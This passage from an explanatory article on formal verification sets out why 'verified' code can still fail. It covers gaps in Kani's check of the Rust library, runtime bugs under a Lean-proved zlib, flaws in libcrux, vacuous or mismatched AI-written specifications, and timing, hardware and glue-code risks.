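The effort found no new memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues attribute the 4,778 failures to time limits, features that Kani doesn't support and missing models of outside code. The lack of new vulnerabilities is good evidence that a strict compiler, heavy testing and years of use can leave very few errors of the kinds Kani detects.

This is weaker evidence about the hardest code. About 85% of the verified functions are ordinary safe ones, where errors were least likely. About half of the library's 33,955 functions got no automatic harness, often because they work on many types of data and Kani needs a specific one. Kani also misses some kinds of undefined behaviour, such as errors in which threads interfere with each other. Developers had reported more than 74 bugs of this general sort in the library over the previous three years, so testing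 had missed some.

Most of these proofs don't show that a function returns the right answer. Only 989 functions passed verification against a written contract, and most of those contracts concern safety. Le Blanc and Lam explain that Rust has an agreed list of undefined behaviours to rule out, but nobody has agreed what full correctness would mean for the whole library.

### Bugs in and around verified code

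People have found serious bugs in software labeled "verified". *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory for every Lean program. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it described an ideal Lean program, and the actual program ran on a runtime that nobody had verified.

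Another example is the libcrux library, which its developers promote as formally verified but which accepted ML-DSA signatures with oversized numbers in $z$. Nobody can have correctly proved that this code accepted exactly the signatures the standard allows, because it didn't. Calling a whole library verified hides such gaps, so an overseer needs to know which functions have proofs and what has been proved about them.

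Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI makes this problem worse when it writes the specification and nobody reviews it. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, but they support the point with other people's experiments. In one, a model had to translate a deliberately false piece of reasoning into Lean: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct answer is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the statement has no cases to check and Lean accepts it as true.

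The same thing could happen to the laptop's signature verifier. If its theorem applied only to keys of an impossible length, any program would satisfy it. A reviewer could discover this with one published test vector, because the genuine key in it would fail the theorem's precondition.

Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that wrote Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones, so a second model can't reliably replace a person who reads the theorem.

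A related mistake is to prove something about a description of the program instead of the program itself. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database, it returned more or less the textbook version of etcd's underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Tools like Aeneas avoid this by translating the code mechanically, though people then have to trust the translator.

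### Timing, hardware and the code in between

Even a complete proof about a program's results doesn't cover how long the program takes to run. SymCrypt's developers write their Rust code so that its running time shouldn't depend on secret values, but their proofs don't check this, and a compiler can introduce such a dependence. They look for leaks by fuzzing and analysing the compiled program, which works against known kinds of leak on x86 processors, but they describe the protection as informal.

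Proofs also rest on a model of the hardware. The SymCrypt researchers transcribed the behaviour of special processor instructions from the manufacturers' manuals. A real processor can differ from its manual, as AMD's Zen 5 chips did with their faulty random-number instruction, and a proof based on the manual would still have succeeded. The natural way to check such a model is to test it. One of the challenges for contributors to the Rust library concerned these special instructions. The winning entry, from the company Cryspen, compared the results of models of the instructions with those of the real instructions on random inputs.

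The most common gap is probably in the ordinary code around a verified component, since most of the vulnerabilities in Lazar and colleagues' study were outside the libraries. Suppose the laptop has a fully verified ML-DSA verifier, but the updater treats the verifier's "invalid" result as "accept". The laptop would install a forged update even though the theorem about the verifier is still true. A test that tries to install one forged update would expose the mistake in seconds.
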